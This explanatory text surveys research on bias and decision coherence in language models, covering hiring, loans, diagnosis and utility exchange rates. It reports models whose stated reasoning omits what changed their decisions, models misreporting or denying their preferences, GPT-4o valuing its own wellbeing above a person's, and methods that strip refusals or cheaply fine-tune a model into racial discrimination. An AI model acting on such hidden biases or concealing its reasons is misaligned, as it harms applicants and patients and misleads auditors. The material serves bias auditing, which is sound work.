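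The researchers tested 15 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models came to favour particular groups for particular jobs more strongly than people who had played the same game. OpenAI's o3 divided the groups between jobs most sharply. Within a model family, newer and larger models with better reasoning were more biased.

The researchers think this happens because models explore too little, meaning they repeat what has worked instead of trying other options to learn more about them. For example, a player might always hire from the group with the best success rate, in a job where half of all hires succeed. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds and the first Aima doctor fails, the Aima success rate is 0%, and the Tufa rate can never fall that low because it includes a success. The player therefore never hires another Aima doctor and never gets the evidence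 that would correct the mistake. Stronger models may do this more because they draw more precise conclusions from past results.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar habit in a game with no social groups. In each game, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose 100 times between Planet X and Planet Y, each of which held gold on a quarter of visits. Human players in an earlier experiment had divided their visits almost evenly. With the randomness turned down, each model made at least 80% of its visits to one planet in 90% to 97% of games. After finding nothing, it switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. All three almost always visited X first, so the order of the options could influence which planet each model visited most.

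Wang and colleagues described the models' behaviour with two equations:

New value of the visited planet = old value + A × (reward − old value)

Probability of choosing Y = σ(τ × (value of Y − value of X))

Both values start at 0. A reward counts as 1 and an empty visit as 0. A is the learning rate, and τ is how strongly a difference in value affects the next choice. σ turns a number into a probability, as in Huang's formula in the last section. The value of the planet the model doesn't visit stays the same, as the Aima record did.

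When the planets paid equally, the estimates of A were between 0.09 and 0.22, and those of τ were almost 5, the highest value the analysis allowed. With A = 0.2 and τ = 5, one success on X raises its value to 0.2 and the chance of choosing X again to 73%, and a second success raises that chance to 86%. With τ = 1, the chances would be only 55% and 59%. A strong preference can therefore form after two lucky visits.

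Raising the randomness setting didn't fix the problem. In a version where one planet really was better, the highest setting cut Gemini 2.5's average from about 74 rewards per 100 visits to 50, and some of its answers were invalid. Useful exploration means checking options about which little is known, and random answers don't do that efficiently.

The planet experiment supports the explanation for the hiring game but can't prove it, because the two tasks were different. If the explanation is right, a matched-pair test on a newly installed hiring model would show no bias against the Aima. The bias would appear later, if the system kept a record of its hires and used that record in new decisions. Real employers are especially exposed to this problem because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

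### Agents that act for a person

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots make many small choices for their users, most of them outside medicine and hiring. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in such everyday decisions. They took activities from the American Time Use Survey and had GPT-5.4 turn them into scenarios with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.

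GPT-5.4 created 20 characters for each of several groups that differed in race, gender identity or political ideology. It gave each character a name, background and preferences, then made choices on their behalf. It tended to choose offline options for very conservative characters, such as completing the census on paper, and repeatedly chose more privacy for non-binary characters. Across 20 scenarios, it chose a formal channel, such as an online booking portal, 39.9% of the time for Native American and Pacific Islander characters, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

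The researchers measured each gap as the highest group's rate of choosing an option minus the lowest group's rate. With six racial groups of 20 characters each, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 28 percentage points if every character were equally likely to choose either option. The researchers therefore compared each gap with simulations in which all groups had the same rate, and kept it only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

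This produced 506 cases. That number does not measure how common such biases are, because the researchers deliberately searched for them. When a scenario showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could rewrite it up to three times, using the previous result as feedback. Over four attempts, a scenario with no real bias would have up to a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of passing the test at least once. The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity and a type of identity, so if none of the biases were real, chance would produce at most about 150 cases on average. They found far more, but an individual case in the atlas could still be a false alarm.

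These comparisons are also less controlled than a matched pair, because the characters differ in more than their group. If GPT-5.4 gives its Native American characters a preference for dealing with people in person, their later choices follow from that preference. The bias is then in how the model describes the person, as it was when ChatGPT wrote résumés.

The researchers also asked 500 US adults which of 306 cases most deserved a review. Participants cared more about broad relevance and high stakes than about the size of the gap. Some accepted stereotypes they found believable. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that the model portrayed women as overly fearful, while another thought the behaviour was realistic. Reviewers can therefore miss a bias they share with the model.

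### Why studies find opposite directions

Several hiring studies found that models favour women. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) randomised the identities on about 361,000 résumés and found that models from that period scored women higher than similarly qualified men. The gap implied a difference of one to two percentage points in the chance of being hired. In *JobFair* (2024), seven of ten models showed a significant gender gap, mostly to the disadvantage of men. The *PNAS* study can partly reconcile these results with evidence of bias against women, because if the direction of the bias depends on the occupation, a study's average depends on which occupations it includes.

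The decision also depends on whether a model compares people or scores them separately. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models choosing between equally qualified men and women picked the women more often, although the same models gave their résumés almost equal scores when rating them one at a time. Having to choose can magnify a slight preference. A model that rates one candidate at 8.01 and another at 8.00 may pick the first nearly every time if it must pick one. An employer who ranks applicants against each other therefore can't rely on a test that scored them separately.

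Models can also react differently to the same identity depending on how the prompt conveys it. In the *PNAS* study, stating an applicant's gender did not always have the same effect as implying it with a name. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that researchers also measure bias in different ways. One study may compare accuracy across groups, while another may compare the share of recommendations each group gets.

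Fine-tuning for fairness might be another cause. An instruction to favour women caused a large overcorrection, and training could have a similar effect. But the résumé experiments didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether this happened.

### When a difference is justified

In medicine, a described identity may be a legitimate reason for a different decision if it changes the probability of illness. Suppose the same symptoms mean a 12% chance of an illness in men and an 8% chance in women. At the hospital's referral threshold of 10%, the assistant should refer the man but not the woman. This breaks equal treatment in the simplest sense, but it follows from weighing the harm of a missed illness against the harm of an unnecessary referral in the same way for both patients.

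The argument works only if the two probabilities are right. If doctors have often missed the illness in women, the records will understate women's risk, and so will a model trained on them. A clinician also has to check that the difference applies to this illness and that the symptoms in the letter don't already account for it.

Some of the differences in Omar and colleagues' study fail this test. For example, a higher income doesn't make a scan more informative. Higher rates of depression in a patient's group might justify somewhat more mental health screening, but Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, notes that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences. In the UT Southwestern study, the outcomes provide a check. If a record of frequent visits signalled lower risk, adding it should have improved the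 models' choices overall. To find out whether it did, a hospital would need to count the cases where the detail corrected a wrong choice as well as the harmful changes.

Hiring law places tighter limits on using group averages. *JobFair* distinguishes statistical bias, in which a model uses gender to fill in missing information about an applicant, from taste-based bias, which remains however much information the model has. Testers can tell them apart by adding information about the applicant and checking whether the gap between genders shrinks. But under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, an employer that rejects an applicant because of sex or race generally can't defend the decision by showing that the statistical guess was accurate. The law makes a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, but not for race.

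A screening tool can also cause legal trouble without using gender directly. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Whether the 4.8-point gap from the *PNAS* study would fall below that threshold depends on how many people pass the screen. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, the women's rate is about 90% of the men's, which is above the threshold. If only 20% of men and 15.2% of women pass, the ratio drops to 76%. A ratio below 80% doesn't settle whether the tool is unlawful, since an employer may be able to show that the screen is necessary for the job.

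The ratio also depends on which applicants an auditor groups together. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million real applications that one vendor's algorithms had assessed. They found disadvantages for Black and Asian applicants only when they examined each position separately. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, and Carrasco Farré wants them audited occupation by occupation, because the models in the *PNAS* study would have passed an audit that averaged across occupations.

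## Biases that ordinary tests do not show

Auditors can miss a gap between groups if they average results across occupations. They can also miss a bias if a fairness test scores a refusal as a fair answer, or if they trust the model's written reasons when those omit what changed the decision. A matched-pair test may find equal treatment under one prompt when another prompt would produce a gap.

### When a refusal counts as a fair answer

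Many fairness tests include questions that have no fair answer, such as which of two strangers is the criminal, and score a model well if it declines to choose. Developers train models to decline such questions. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi et al., 2026) cites a test of GPT-4 on BBQ, a standard set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, in which the model refused 98% of the time. But a refusal reveals little about a model's other decisions, because a hiring system that won't name the best nationality still has to score every résumé.

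Researchers call a preference a silenced bias if it appears only once a model stops refusing to answer. To look for such preferences, they wrote 4,800 questions, each of which names a role and asks the model to pick the most likely person from ten groups, such as ten nationalities. Some roles were admirable (a strong job candidate), some harmful (a healthcare scammer) and some neutral (a person who takes walks). The researchers put these questions to ten models whose weights anyone can download. The five models for which they report figures gave usable answers to only 13% to 49% of the questions. After the researchers altered the models' internal activity to weaken the tendency to refuse, the same five models answered 94% to 100%.

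The main measure was the gap between the most and least favoured groups:

Gap = share of answers naming the most-chosen group − share naming the least-chosen group

The gap is 0 if a model picks all ten groups equally often (10% of answers each) and 1 if it always picks the same one. Llama 3.1 8B named Americans as the strongest job candidates in about 91% of its answers, and Black people as the most likely to reoffend in about 56%. Qwen 14B picked overweight people for most of the harmful roles. All ten models picked some groups more often than others, and newer or larger models were not consistently fairer.

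These figures probably exaggerate the effect on real decisions, because forced choices magnify slight preferences, as they did in hiring. The 91% doesn't mean that Llama would interview nine Americans for every non-American.

Weakening refusals might also create preferences that the model didn't have before. The researchers tested this by running BBQ on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the change, and the bias scores barely changed. But refusals on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so the test provides little evidence about cases where weakening turns almost every refusal into an answer. The researchers also showed that a cruder method, adding text designed to trick the models into answering, is unreliable. Two versions of the text produced different preferences, so some of the apparent bias must have come from the text itself.

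An organisation can avoid the basic mistake without access to a model's internals. It can count refusals separately from fair answers and test the decision the model will actually make.

### When the stated reasons omit the cause

A reviewer can read a reasoning model's written steps to look for improper reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for biases that this reviewer would miss. The paper calls a bias unverbalised if a detail changes a model's decisions but the model rarely cites that detail as a reason.

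The search begins by sorting the cases, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and taking three from each. Without seeing the tested model's answers, a language model reads these 30 cases and proposes features that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the application. For each feature, another model edits the applications into matched pairs, one version with the feature stronger and one with it weaker. A third model discards features whose edits also changed something else. This step removed 42% of the candidates.

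The tested model then decides both versions of each case. Let b be the number of pairs in which it approves only the version with the feature, and c the number in which it approves only the other version. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, compares the two:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Noise flips decisions in both directions about equally often, so b and c should be close if the feature has no effect. Suppose 200 of 2,500 pairs flip, 140 toward approval and 60 toward rejection. Then χ² is 32, a value that chance would produce less than once in a million tests, and the feature has raised the approval rate by 3.2 percentage points. The researchers required stronger evidence for each feature when they tested more features, to limit false alarms.

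Finally, a language model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. The bias counts as unverbalised if the reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of them. Repeating the applicant's religion in a summary doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions and found 49 unverbalised biases, with an average effect of 3.5 percentage points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. They also found biases that earlier studies of the same tasks had not tested for. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and QwQ-32B favoured résumés that mentioned Spanish for a job that didn't require it.

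In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported earning $156,564 a year. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income a strength and approved the loan. Neither explanation cited his race. A single pair could be noise, but over 1,490 pairs the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so the bias is visible only when the paired decisions are compared.

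The researchers tested the search by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply particular biases and hide them. The search found 34 of 40. When they told the model to state its biases openly, the search correctly excluded all 40.

A model with few unverbalised biases may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. If Grok notes an applicant's ethnicity, calls it irrelevant and is influenced by it anyway, the search excludes the case. The search also can't find a feature that nobody proposes, although users can add their own. A physician could suggest details in a referral letter that a general-purpose model wouldn't think of, and would also have to judge which of the detected effects are legitimate. (A model can also misreport how it weighs different errors, which requires a different kind of test.)

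### Equal decisions from unequal internals

A model can also pass a matched-pair test while its internal calculations still distinguish between the groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, with one typical of Black applicants and the other of White applicants. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name. With so few changes, any real gap on applications like these is probably below one percentage point.

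Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the representations inside Gemma, which are the long lists of numbers that each of the model's 48 processing steps, called layers, passes to the next. At every layer, they subtracted the average representation for White names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then shrank to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, it was about 1% of the size of the whole representation.

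To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it while the model was reading an application:

New representation = original representation + d × α × μ

Here μ is the average difference, d is +1 to push towards the Black names or −1 to push towards the White names, and α is the strength of the push. The application and the model's weights stayed the same. The researchers started with 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved. In layers 18 to 24, a push with α = 40 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. When they took μ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, all 32 approvals became denials at α = 10. The opposite push on applications with Black-associated names had much less effect.

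Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to suppress racial information without removing it. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for gender in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*.

The mortgage experiment shows that the difference can affect a decision, but only when researchers magnify it. The names produce a push of about α = 1, and approvals were equal at that strength. At α = 40, the push is roughly 40% of the size of the whole representation, which can break a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it often stopped the model from giving either of the two permitted answers, so that test was inconclusive.

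As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with differences between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so the control doesn't separate the effect of race from the effect of a stronger push. The contrast between the two directions in Gemma is better evidence because both pushes were equally strong. The direction of that contrast varies by model, though. Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two groups equally, but the push worked best on its decisions about applicants with Black-associated names.

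### Measuring effort instead of decisions

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, but they can often measure how much a model writes while reasoning. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used this measure to adapt the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and tend to respond faster when the pairings match a stereotype. They instructed a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then asked where a name such as Steve belonged. The instruction determined the right answer, so they could compare how much reasoning each pairing required.

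OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning on average when a pairing went against the usual association. Three other models showed the same tendency in most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in the tests on gender and race, and it often recognised the task as a bias test. o3-mini mostly refused pairings that contradicted a stereotype (85% of its refusals), while Claude mostly refused pairings that matched one (84%).

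Extra reasoning is weak evidence of a biased decision. All five models also wrote more when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the test detects unfamiliar pairings of any kind. *Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)* (2023) describes a review in which physicians' scores on the race version of the human test had no significant correlation with their decisions in eight of nine studies.

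The evidence of a connection is stronger in language models. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* and found that stronger implicit associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. The associations may not have caused the choices, since both could come from the same training text. But the finding still gives hospitals a reason to test the decisions of a model with strong implicit associations.

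### Whether an internal bias matters in use

A latent bias is a bias in decisions, so an internal difference that never changes a decision under realistic inputs doesn't qualify and may be harmless. Gemma's equal mortgage approvals support this view. Internal stereotypes also predict a model's answers only imperfectly. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between the two in the chat version of Llama 2, so they share only about 30% of their variation. Removing a model's representation of race could even backfire, because *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that suppressing such concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias.

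The opposing argument is that people change prompts, retrain models and use them for new tasks, and any of these changes could bring a suppressed difference into play. Tripathy and Buckmann tested prompts by having a second model repeatedly rewrite the mortgage instructions. It searched for versions that lowered approvals for Black-associated names without openly asking for racial bias. They ran the search four times and tried each winning prompt on 500 new pairs:

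| Did the prompt tell the model to consider the name? | Approved, White-associated names | Approved, Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Yes | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| No | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| No | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The largest gaps appeared when the prompt included an instruction to consider the name, which a lender is unlikely to add by accident. The third prompt is more worrying because it specified applicants with an established professional background, which a real lender might want. With that prompt, the approval rate for Black-associated names was half that for White-associated names. The search was designed to find the worst prompts, so it can't show how often ordinary ones cause a gap.

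The researchers also fine-tuned the model to deny applicants with Black-associated names. This took changes to only 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters and cost less than a dollar. The result shows how easily someone could undo the model's equal treatment, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden prejudice, because any model that can tell two sets of names apart might learn to reject one just as quickly. A useful control would train the model to reject an arbitrary set of names and compare how much training each bias took.

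Some systems feed a model's internal representations directly to other software, so training the model to give fair answers doesn't protect them from bias in those representations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) raises this problem for models that process images. When a picture didn't clearly show a worker's gender, the models' internal representations associated florists and nurses with women, but some, possibly most, of the models answered "male" when they had to choose.

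Gemma 3 12B treated both groups equally in the mortgage test, but not in a university admissions test by Arcuschin and colleagues. In the admissions test, it accepted applicants with White-sounding names 5.8 percentage points less often than applicants with minority-sounding names, usually without citing ethnicity as a reason. The task was not the only difference between the tests, since the model wrote out its reasoning in the admissions test and answered with a single letter in the mortgage test.

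Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require developers to test a model's internals as well as its decisions. However, an auditor who relied on the internal test from the mortgage experiment would have looked for harm to the wrong group in admissions. Pushing Gemma's representation towards Black names led to mortgage denials, but the model favoured minority applicants in admissions.

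## Measuring whether a model's decisions are coherent

Gemma treated two groups equally in a mortgage test and unequally in an admissions test. Such a model may have no stable priorities, or it may have some that the tests capture badly. Researchers investigate this by measuring coherence. Some compare a model's decisions with the probabilities it reports within a single task, such as diagnosis. Others ask a model to choose between hundreds of unrelated outcomes and check whether its choices fit a single ranking.

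### Testing a reported probability against a decision

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the single-task approach they used in their February diagnosis experiments. They give a model a description of a patient and ask for the probability that the patient has a condition. They ask for a diagnosis in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other. The model can answer yes or no, or defer.

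A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs. The researchers don't know what utility a model assigns to each outcome, so they look for combinations of beliefs and choices that no set of utilities could explain. They allow for some randomness in the choices and for agents that treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, as people often do.

One test checks whether the reported probability contains everything the model knows about the outcome. Suppose the hospital assistant reports a 30% chance of illness for 200 patients, and 60 of them turn out to be ill. If 30% is the assistant's real estimate for all 200, it can't tell the ill patients from the healthy ones, so it should refer both groups at about the same rate. If it refers 70% of the ill patients and 40% of the healthy ones, something in the letters affected the decisions without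 affecting the reported probabilities. In symbols, a coherent agent satisfies:

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p)

Suppose a model reports a probability p that a patient is ill and chooses an action a, and let θ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. Once p is known, learning θ should not help predict a, a property called conditional independence. If the model fails this test, no rational agent could hold the reported belief and choose in this way. Passing the test proves much less, because a model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would also pass.

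The other main test checks whether decisions move in the right direction as the probability rises. The advantage of referring a patient over not referring is:

Advantage = p × (gain from referring an ill patient) + (1 − p) × (gain from referring a healthy patient)

The gain for a healthy patient is normally negative. Whatever the two gains are, the formula is a straight line in p, so the advantage can't rise over one range of probabilities and fall over another. If the assistant refers 60% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of illness, it should refer at least 60% of those it gives a 50% chance. Testers group the cases by reported probability, compare every pair of groups, and count the reversals that are too large to be explained by chance.

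When a model can answer yes, answer no or defer, this monotonicity test compares two actions at a time. It must also assume that the option to defer doesn't change the relative odds of yes and no. Reversals that involve deferral are therefore weaker evidence of incoherence.

### Results in four diagnosis tasks

The experiments covered structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the fever and crying cases came from statistical models that a pediatrician had built. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one with high reasoning and one with minimal reasoning. They gave each model 200 cases per task and presented each case five times.

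All 16 combinations of model and task failed the conditional-independence test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each model's decisions from its reported probabilities, then gave the program the patients' true conditions as well. In four combinations, the added information improved the predictions by less than 1% or made them worse. The largest improvement was 23%, for DeepSeek on fever.

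Some of these failures could occur even if the model's probabilities were sincere. For example, a model might be more cautious with older patients, who are also more likely to be ill, and its decisions would then carry information about illness. The researchers checked for this by also giving the prediction program all of the patient's details. The improvements usually shrank, but 12 of the 16 remained statistically significant.

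The models did better on monotonicity. When the choice was between yes and no, 15 of the 16 combinations had no significant reversals. The exception was Llama on diabetes, with reversals in half of the comparisons. Reversals were more common when one of the options was to defer, reaching 33% in the worst case. GPT-5 with high reasoning had none in any task.

The same paper also tested whether the models' probability estimates changed when the prompt named a scoring rule. They shouldn't, because a patient's chance of illness doesn't depend on how the estimate is scored. Llama's estimates typically moved by about 22 percentage points. Those of GPT-5 with high reasoning moved by about 7, which is no more than they varied between repeated runs.

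A model's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. If half of all patients like this one have a symptom, and the chance of illness is 40% with the symptom and 10% without it, the overall chance must be 25%. The models typically violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best at following it, and the models whose decisions best matched their probabilities were not clearly better than the others. Checking the arithmetic of a model's probabilities is therefore a poor substitute for testing its decisions.

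### Recovering the costs behind the choices

If a model's choices roughly follow its probabilities, researchers can work backwards to its cost function. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this in May with the same models and tasks. They took the expected losses from the referral rule, which are (1 − p) × c_FP for answering yes (a possible false alarm) and p × c_FN for answering no (a possible missed illness), and added a fixed cost, c_D, for deferring. The researchers then used a logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices. It assumes that people or programs usually choose the action with the lowest loss, but sometimes choose another, especially when the losses are close:

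Pr(a) = e^(−loss of a) / (sum of e^(−loss) over all three actions)

Suppose an assistant makes the following decisions on 200 patients:

| Reported chance of illness | Yes | No | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (100 patients) | 23 | 35 | 42 |
| 50% (100 patients) | 47 | 6 | 47 |

Under the logit model, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two counts equals the difference between the two losses. Comparing yes with no gives one equation for each row:

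At 50%: 0.5 × c_FN − 0.5 × c_FP = ln(47/6) ≈ 2.06

At 20%: 0.2 × c_FN − 0.8 × c_FP = ln(23/35) ≈ −0.42

Solving them gives c_FP ≈ 2.1 and c_FN ≈ 6.2. In the 50% row, yes and defer are equally common, so their losses must be equal, and c_D ≈ 0.5 × 2.1 ≈ 1.0. Only the ratios matter. This assistant acts as if a false alarm were twice as bad as a deferral, and a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm. With these values, the best policy is to answer no when the probability of illness is below about 17%, answer yes when it is above 50%, and defer in between.

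Real data contain many different probabilities, so no set of costs fits every equation exactly. The researchers chose the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. This method depends on the reported probabilities, which the February tests showed were imperfect. To see how much this mattered, they added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the estimated cost ratios typically changed by 2.5% or less.

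### Costs that models report and costs that fit their choices

Yamin and colleagues scored each set of costs by the share of a model's decisions that it explained. A decision counted as explained if it had the lowest expected loss, given those costs and the probability in use. They also asked each model directly for the relative costs of the three outcomes, and scored its answer in the same way:

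| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its ordinary decisions | Costs fitted after the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models showed latent coherence, in that the fitted costs explained 61% to 82% of their ordinary decisions while the costs they reported explained 24% to 58%. Asking for the costs for one specific patient instead of the condition in general didn't reliably improve the match (28% to 60%). The models usually reported a much higher cost for missed illness, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied.

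The gap probably exaggerates how badly models describe themselves. The researchers chose the fitted costs to match the decisions, which gave those costs an advantage over the reported ones. The wording of the question matters more. The researchers asked what the costs "should be", so a model could have given a sensible opinion about medicine that its own decisions didn't follow. That is still a problem for a hospital that relies on the answer, but it is different from a model misreporting its own policy. The researchers also described deferral in that question as sending the patient for further testing, while in the decision prompt they only asked whether the model could make a decision.

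A high score for the fitted costs doesn't always mean the model weighed its options carefully either. A model that defers on every patient is perfectly consistent with a deferral cost of zero, and several models deferred almost every time in some of the tasks. On diabetes, the fitted costs explained 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its reported costs explained none. One would expect scores this extreme from a model that gives nearly every patient the same answer. A noisy model, by contrast, can score low even if the fitted costs are exactly right. In the worked example, the best action at 20% is to defer, but the assistant does so in only 42 of 100 cases.

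Supplying a probability made the models' decisions much more consistent, but it also changed the trade-off those decisions implied. Models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse compared with making an error. This happened even when the number was the model's own estimate from another conversation, which shouldn't have added any information. The prompt included only the statement that the probability "has been estimated", so a model may have treated it as the result of a reliable test. Whatever the reason, a hospital that adds a risk score to a prompt may also change how the model weighs a missed illness against a deferral.

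### Telling a model which costs to use

The obvious remedy is to put the desired costs in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried several sets of costs, estimated the implied ratios again, and measured how far each ratio had moved towards its target:

Progress = log(new ratio / old ratio) / log(target ratio / old ratio)

Suppose an assistant acts as if a missed illness were twice as bad as a false alarm, and the hospital tells it to use a ratio of 8. Progress is 1 if its new decisions imply a ratio of 8, and 0.5 if they imply 4. If they imply 1, progress is −0.5 because the instruction has made the problem worse.

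The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed close to the target (between 0.8 and 1.2) more often than the other models. It moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek moved the wrong way most often, while Llama was the most likely to overshoot. The ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms moved the wrong way more often than the cost of deferral.

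The fitted costs were useful for predicting which instructions would help. For each model and task, the researchers calculated how much the losses would fall if the model kept its probabilities and adopted the target costs exactly. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the instruction. They take this as support for separating beliefs from preferences, but the higher correlation is partly circular because those costs were fitted to the same decisions whose losses they were used to predict. The 0.56 correlation better indicates how well a hospital could predict an instruction's effect in advance.

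The researchers predicted how much a model would improve if its beliefs were corrected with better probabilities. Their predictions had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements, because the new information also changed the model's implied costs.

### Exchange rates between lives

Diagnosis involves only a few possible outcomes, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have coherent preferences across a wide range of outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or physicists discovering a new particle, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to choose which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair to each model 20 times, half of them in reverse order.

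The researchers assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

Pr(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The function Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 92% of the time. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce the model's choices.

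No set of utilities can reproduce choices that go in circles, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, such cycles made up less than 1% of randomly chosen triples. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting. In a later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues applied the same method to a program that answered at random, and the predictions were right 50.3% of the time. Larger models were generally more coherent. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

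To compare the value of different lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The utility a model assigns to N lives in a country is U = a ln N + b, where a measures how strongly the model responds to larger numbers and b measures how much it favours the country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

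An exchange rate is easy to misread because it depends on a as well as b. If two countries' values of b differ by 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 lives to one when a is 1, but about 12 to one when a is 0.2. A model with only a slight preference between countries can therefore produce a high exchange rate if it barely distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred.

### How much depends on the question format

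The main objection to these exchange rates is that the prompt didn't let a model rate two lives as equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o similar questions with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint, and the model consistently rated lives in different countries as equal. When the researchers removed the midpoint, its answers again produced a ranking of countries like the original one.

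Many models choose a neutral option when they have one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values, and these made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. Forcing a model to choose can therefore make it look more decisive than it is.

A neutral option doesn't always remove a preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports tests of social bias in which adding a neutral option rarely shifted the balance between groups by more than five percentage points, and sometimes widened the gap. Models that chose the neutral answer more often were not reliably less biased. Like refusals in fairness tests, choosing the neutral answer may be a habit learned in training that affects only the questions that offer one.

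The two formats suit different decisions. If a hospital has one bed and two patients, the model's tie-breaking preference will determine who gets the bed, so a forced choice is a realistic test. If the model can recommend treating both patients, a test with a neutral option is more realistic, and GPT-4o's ranking of countries might never affect a decision.

The original question's wording about states of the world causes a separate problem, because it mixes the value of a life with what else the news implies. News that ten people in Japan have survived cholera is good, but it also implies that there is cholera in Japan, where the disease is rare. A model could prefer the same news from a country where cholera is common without valuing Japanese lives less.

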